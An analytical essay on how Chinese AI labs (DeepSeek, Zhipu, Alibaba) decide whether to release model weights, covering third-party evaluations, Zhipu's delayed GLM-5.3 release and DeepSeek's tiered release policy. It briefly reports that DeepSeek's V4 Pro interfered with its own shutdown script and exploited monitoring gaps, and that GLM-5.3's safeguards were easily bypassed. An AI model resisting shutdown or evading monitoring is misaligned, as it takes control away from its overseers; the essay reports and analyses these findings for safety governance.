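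Even the unguarded results may understate the risk from a downloaded copy. Concordia AI tested the model through an API without changing the weights, so the results don't cover copies that an attacker has modified to remove refusals. Concordia AI published the evaluation more than three months after the date of the version it tested, too late to influence that release.

### How far to trust Concordia AI

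DeepSeek paid for the evaluation. According to Concordia AI, the two sides agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome, and DeepSeek had no say in the design, the interpretation or which findings to publish. These are good terms, but DeepSeek can still choose a different tester next time, and Concordia AI has a consulting business that depends on good relations with clients.

Concordia AI also co-wrote the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a template for developers' safety policies, so it has some stake in showing that Chinese companies are making progress. The European AI Office chose it as one of 20 organisations for a workshop on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators, which suggests it has relevant experience but doesn't show that it is independent.

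The evaluation's unfavorable findings are therefore easier to believe than its favorable ones. Concordia AI had no obvious reason to exaggerate the shutdown problem, and another Chinese safety group, Fangcun AI, had found a similar one a month earlier. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), DeepSeek's latest model had better safety controls than earlier versions but could still disable software meant to shut it down and exploit gaps in monitoring.

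The finding that V4 Pro with guardrails is at least as safe as comparable open-weight models deserves more caution, because it is the one DeepSeek would most like to advertise. Since the weights are public, another laboratory could check the finding without DeepSeek's permission, at least for the model itself.

Government testers could check compliance, but the joint US–UK analysis of Kimi K3 that Webster discusses can't show whether the commitments work, because its developer, Moonshot, didn't sign them. It would be more useful to compare signatories' models with non-signatories', using the same attacks on the same kinds of safeguards, and then again with the guardrails off.

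## Do the companies' own rules now treat weight release as irreversible?

DeepSeek has had written rules on publishing weights since 3 December 2026, and they address irreversibility fairly directly. Zhipu acted in August as though the release of one model deserved special care, but published no rule with it. Alibaba's reasons for opening some models and closing others remain unclear.

### Zhipu's two-week delay

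GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of its improvement came from further training. Zhipu writes in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that hacking ability developed "faster than we expected" during that training. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws in software, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, slightly more than the best American models in Zhipu's comparison. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks, it scored 54.4%, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2, 32.2% for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and 78% for Anthropic's Fable 5.

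Axios reports that Zhipu deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities, so the company can't have been entirely surprised. DeepLearning.AI's article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that Zhipu hadn't planned for the model to improve so much at exploiting them.

Subscribers to Zhipu's coding service could use GLM-5.3 from 14 August. Zhipu planned to release the weights within two weeks, after work to limit the model's potential for attack while keeping its value for defence, according to 杨 (2026), in *智谱发布 GLM-5.3*. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Zhipu reserved the sensitive exploit features for vetted security partners. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said he knew of no Chinese lab that had previously given safety publicly as the reason for delaying a release of weights.

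Zhipu had released the GLM-5.3 weights by 28 August. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that Zhipu announced the release that evening, while the Italian consultancy noze's *GLM-5.3* dates the release to 25 August. Both could be right if Zhipu uploaded the files a few days before announcing them.

It is harder to establish what had changed in the meantime. Zhipu said it had carried out two extra weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation. Its model card has detailed footnotes on how Zhipu ran the benchmarks, but it doesn't include results from the safety evaluation or describe the hardening. The card also doesn't give a level of hacking ability at which Zhipu would have kept the weights private.

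Zhipu announced the release date at the same time as the evaluation, which makes it doubtful that it had such a level in mind. It must have been fairly confident of passing. A very bad result might still have led Zhipu to postpone the release, but outsiders can't know how bad it would have had to be.

Any changes Zhipu made to GLM-5.3's safeguards weren't enough to stop a moderately determined attacker. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple techniques to get past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. These researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu and restricts access to its own best hacking models, so they have an interest in this conclusion. But it is consistent with CAISI's earlier finding that GLM-5.2 refused none of ten exploit-development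 tasks.

Stronger refusals would have helped only partly, because users can train them away. Zhipu acknowledged on X that it wouldn't be able to control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public. Outsiders started adapting the files almost immediately. By 2 September, one set of compressed copies had 74,544 downloads, according to noze.

The two-week delay may have done more good by giving defenders a head start, since flaws they fix stay fixed whatever happens to the weights. At launch, Zhipu opened a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, but two weeks is not long for volunteers who maintain software in their spare time. Anthropic had earlier given defenders longer by offering Claude Mythos Preview only to a selected group. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with it and had a head start of nearly five months over comparable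 open models.

How much harm the release made possible is disputed. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* argues that the alarm may exceed the threat, and cites the joint US–UK evaluation of Kimi K3 in July. K3 didn't manage to run code of its own choosing on the target in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, whereas the strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in 20 tasks on average. That result is much less reassuring about GLM-5.3 than about K3, because GLM-5.3 scored 22 points higher on the same benchmark. Fasano and colleagues report that in September CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

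Zhipu didn't delay the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash in the same way. People had been using it under the pseudonym "Ox Alpha", and Zhipu published the weights under the MIT licence when it revealed what the model was. By 2 September, Flash had 441,348 downloads, almost five times as many as the full model. Treating the two models differently was sensible if Flash is much worse at hacking, but no one can check this until Zhipu publishes a criterion.

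The full model's licence is close to MIT but adds one condition. A company that sells access to hosted models and has annual revenue above $10 billion must pass a security review by Zhipu before it uses GLM-5.3 commercially. This applies to a few technology giants, which are probably the users best able to monitor abuse themselves, but not to a small hosting company with no monitoring.

### DeepSeek's rules for publishing weights

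DeepSeek's policy is more ambitious because it applies to future models, including ones that DeepSeek might badly want to release. The company published a 12-page summary on its website. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains the policy by noting that a developer loses control once the weights are public. DeepSeek therefore assesses the hosted service and the weights separately.

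The assessment covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, testers ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in that channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level. For the weights, they must test the model without the server-side guardrails.

DeepSeek then compares the candidate with both the strongest open-weight models and the leading closed ones. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) describes three possible outcomes.

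- **L1:** The model is below the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek may host it and publish the weights once it passes the ordinary assessment.
- **L2:** The model matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but is below the closed frontier. DeepSeek must analyse how close it comes to a "red line", apply safeguards (preferably ones that still work after release), consider a staged release, and get approval from its ethics committee.
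- **L3:** The model matches or beats the closed frontier. DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless the analysis finds a safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line, and the company records that margin internally.

A model is classified separately in each area, so one with mediocre overall scores could still be L3 in biology. This is good, because a model that writes code poorly could still help an attacker with a pathogen.

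DeepSeek won't go ahead with a release if the remaining risk is unacceptable. It can postpone the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. They come from management and the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee can invite outside experts, but it is essentially employees deciding whether their employer may release its product. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek also requires its safety evaluation teams to be independent of the teams that manage releases, which should help somewhat.

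DeepSeek also promises that the model card for each release will list the risks the company assessed, summarise the results (including any from outside testers) and give the reasons for publishing. Concordia AI's evaluation of V4 Pro came out months after the model, but under the new rule readers should get at least a summary of results on release day. That is too late to prevent a mistake, but critics can use the summary before the next release.

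### The problem with comparing models

Comparing a model with existing open models is a way to judge its marginal risk. If a stronger model is already available for download, keeping a weaker one private achieves little, because an attacker will use the stronger one. On this reasoning, DeepSeek is right to reserve its scrutiny for models that would let people do more than they already can.

The problem is that each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose, hypothetically, that the best open model scores 100 on some dangerous ability and each new release may exceed the previous best by up to 5%. After ten releases the best score could reach about 163 (100 × 1.05¹⁰), a 63% increase, even though each developer could truthfully say that it added no more than 5%.

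DeepSeek has no automatic 5% allowance, since any model that matches the best open one goes to L2. But competitors can raise that baseline without the approval of DeepSeek's committee, so the least cautious publisher of a strong model in effect decides how carefully DeepSeek must examine its next one. If ExploitBench decided the level, a hypothetical DeepSeek model that scored 50% would have been L2 in June 2026, when it would have been far ahead of GLM-5.2. After Zhipu published GLM-5.3, the same model would have been L1, even though it was no safer.

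The upper threshold also moves as American developers release better closed models. A given level of ability then drops from L3 to L2, and later to L1 once somebody publishes an equally strong open model. The best open models are about three months behind closed ones on general ability, so DeepSeek might not have to wait long for a lower classification.

DeepSeek's policy partly guards against small increases in risk adding up. When the company estimates a risk, it has to record the model's cumulative contribution as well as its marginal one. It is unclear how a large cumulative figure would affect a decision.

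The red lines come closest to an absolute limit on risk. Their categories come from version 2.0 of the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, the template by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. In the 2025 version of that framework, yellow lines give early warning and red lines mark intolerable risks. The framework calls for suspending development or deployment of a model that crosses a red line. Such a limit does not rise when a competitor releases a stronger model, so it could stop successive releases from raising the level of risk that developers accept.

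But DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and it doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of the margin for the most capable models. The policy therefore sets a limit in principle, but outsiders can't tell where it is. A more serious problem is that the red-line analysis is required only for L2 and L3 models. If another company published a model well past a red line, DeepSeek could classify a slightly weaker model as L1 even if it was also past that line. The general rule against unacceptable risk should cover this case, but DeepSeek wouldn't have to do the analysis most likely to detect it.

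As a defender of the policy could point out, some of the damage would already have been done by then, but attackers care about cost as well as capability. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro was nearly forty times cheaper to run than GLM-5.2. A somewhat weaker model at that price can add a good deal of risk that a comparison based on capability would not measure, especially when attackers can afford to fail repeatedly.

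The results can also depend on the choice of test. Zhipu reported that GLM-5.3 was ahead of the closed models on CyberGym and well behind them on ExploitBench. If it had been a DeepSeek model, the CyberGym result would have suggested L3 and the ExploitBench result L2. DeepSeek's experts would have had to decide which result mattered more, probably while their colleagues were eager to publish.

The policy might have changed little for V4 Pro. The model trailed the best open-weight models in Concordia AI's evaluation, so it would probably have been rated L1 throughout. DeepSeek could then have published it without the committee's approval, even though the model interfered with its own shutdown script. Testers would still have had to consider that behaviour, because the policy covers a model's inclinations as well as its abilities.

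### Alibaba, and how the three compare

Alibaba has the resources to write a policy at least as detailed as DeepSeek's, but it had not published a safety framework as of June 2026. In its latest releases, it kept Qwen4-Max closed, then released the weights of a smaller model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, on 4 December, according to another headline listed in TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

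A company might keep its strongest model on its own servers and give away the small ones because it is worried about misuse, or because it is a cloud provider that wants customers to pay for the best model. The revenue condition in the Qwen 3.8 licence makes the commercial explanation more plausible, but a company can have both motives.

The table applies the five tests for a release policy to what the companies have published and done.

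| | Zhipu | DeepSeek | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests the model as an attacker could modify it | Unclear; no safety results in the GLM-5.3 model card | Partly: without server-side guardrails | Unclear |
| Sets a threshold for withholding weights | None in the GLM-5.3 model card | Yes, but without numbers | Unclear |
| Approves weights separately from hosting | In practice, for GLM-5.3 | Yes, in writing | In practice, for unclear reasons |
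| Leaves a margin for later improvements | Unclear | Requires a safety margin at L3, of unknown size | Unclear |
| Says who decides, and on what public evidence | Unclear | Internal committee; summary in the model card | Unclear |

DeepSeek gets only "partly" on the first test because attackers can do more than remove the server's filters. They can also retrain the model until it stops refusing, which is harder. TechNode, 程 and 刘 all describe a test without guardrails, but none of them mentions retraining. DeepSeek could close this gap fairly easily by having its testers retrain the model this way before they test it.

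The margin required at L3 could allow for later improvements in tools and techniques if DeepSeek makes it large enough. L2 has no equivalent requirement, and a leading open-weight developer's models would usually fall at that level, since they tend to be ahead of other open models and behind closed ones.

DeepSeek is still well ahead of the other two. It has said in advance that some models should stay on its servers, which the open-source clause in the AI Safety Commitments does not require. But the policy is two days old as of 5 December, and DeepSeek hasn't yet had to give up a release because of it. 刘 doubts whether companies will keep promises of this kind when safety conflicts with commercial interests. DeepSeek could face a sharp conflict if a competitor published a stronger model while the committee was still deliberating.

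### Beijing as a backstop

The Chinese government could make such rules binding on every developer. If all of them had to meet the same standard before publishing weights, a cautious company would lose less by waiting, and careless competitors couldn't keep lowering the standard for everyone else. The State Council's call in June for better rules on AI testing may lead to such a requirement.

It would also mean restraining an industry that the state has helped to build. Meinhardt and colleagues found that government support had played a substantial role in developing open-weight models, though they saw no guarantee that it would continue. Webster argues that Beijing hasn't decided how to balance the benefits of openness against the risks. It has tolerated strong open models so far, but officials might judge one with GLM-5.3's hacking capabilities differently, particularly if somebody used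 it against Chinese targets.

Any new licensing or testing rule would come too late for GLM-5.3 and could apply only to the models that follow it.
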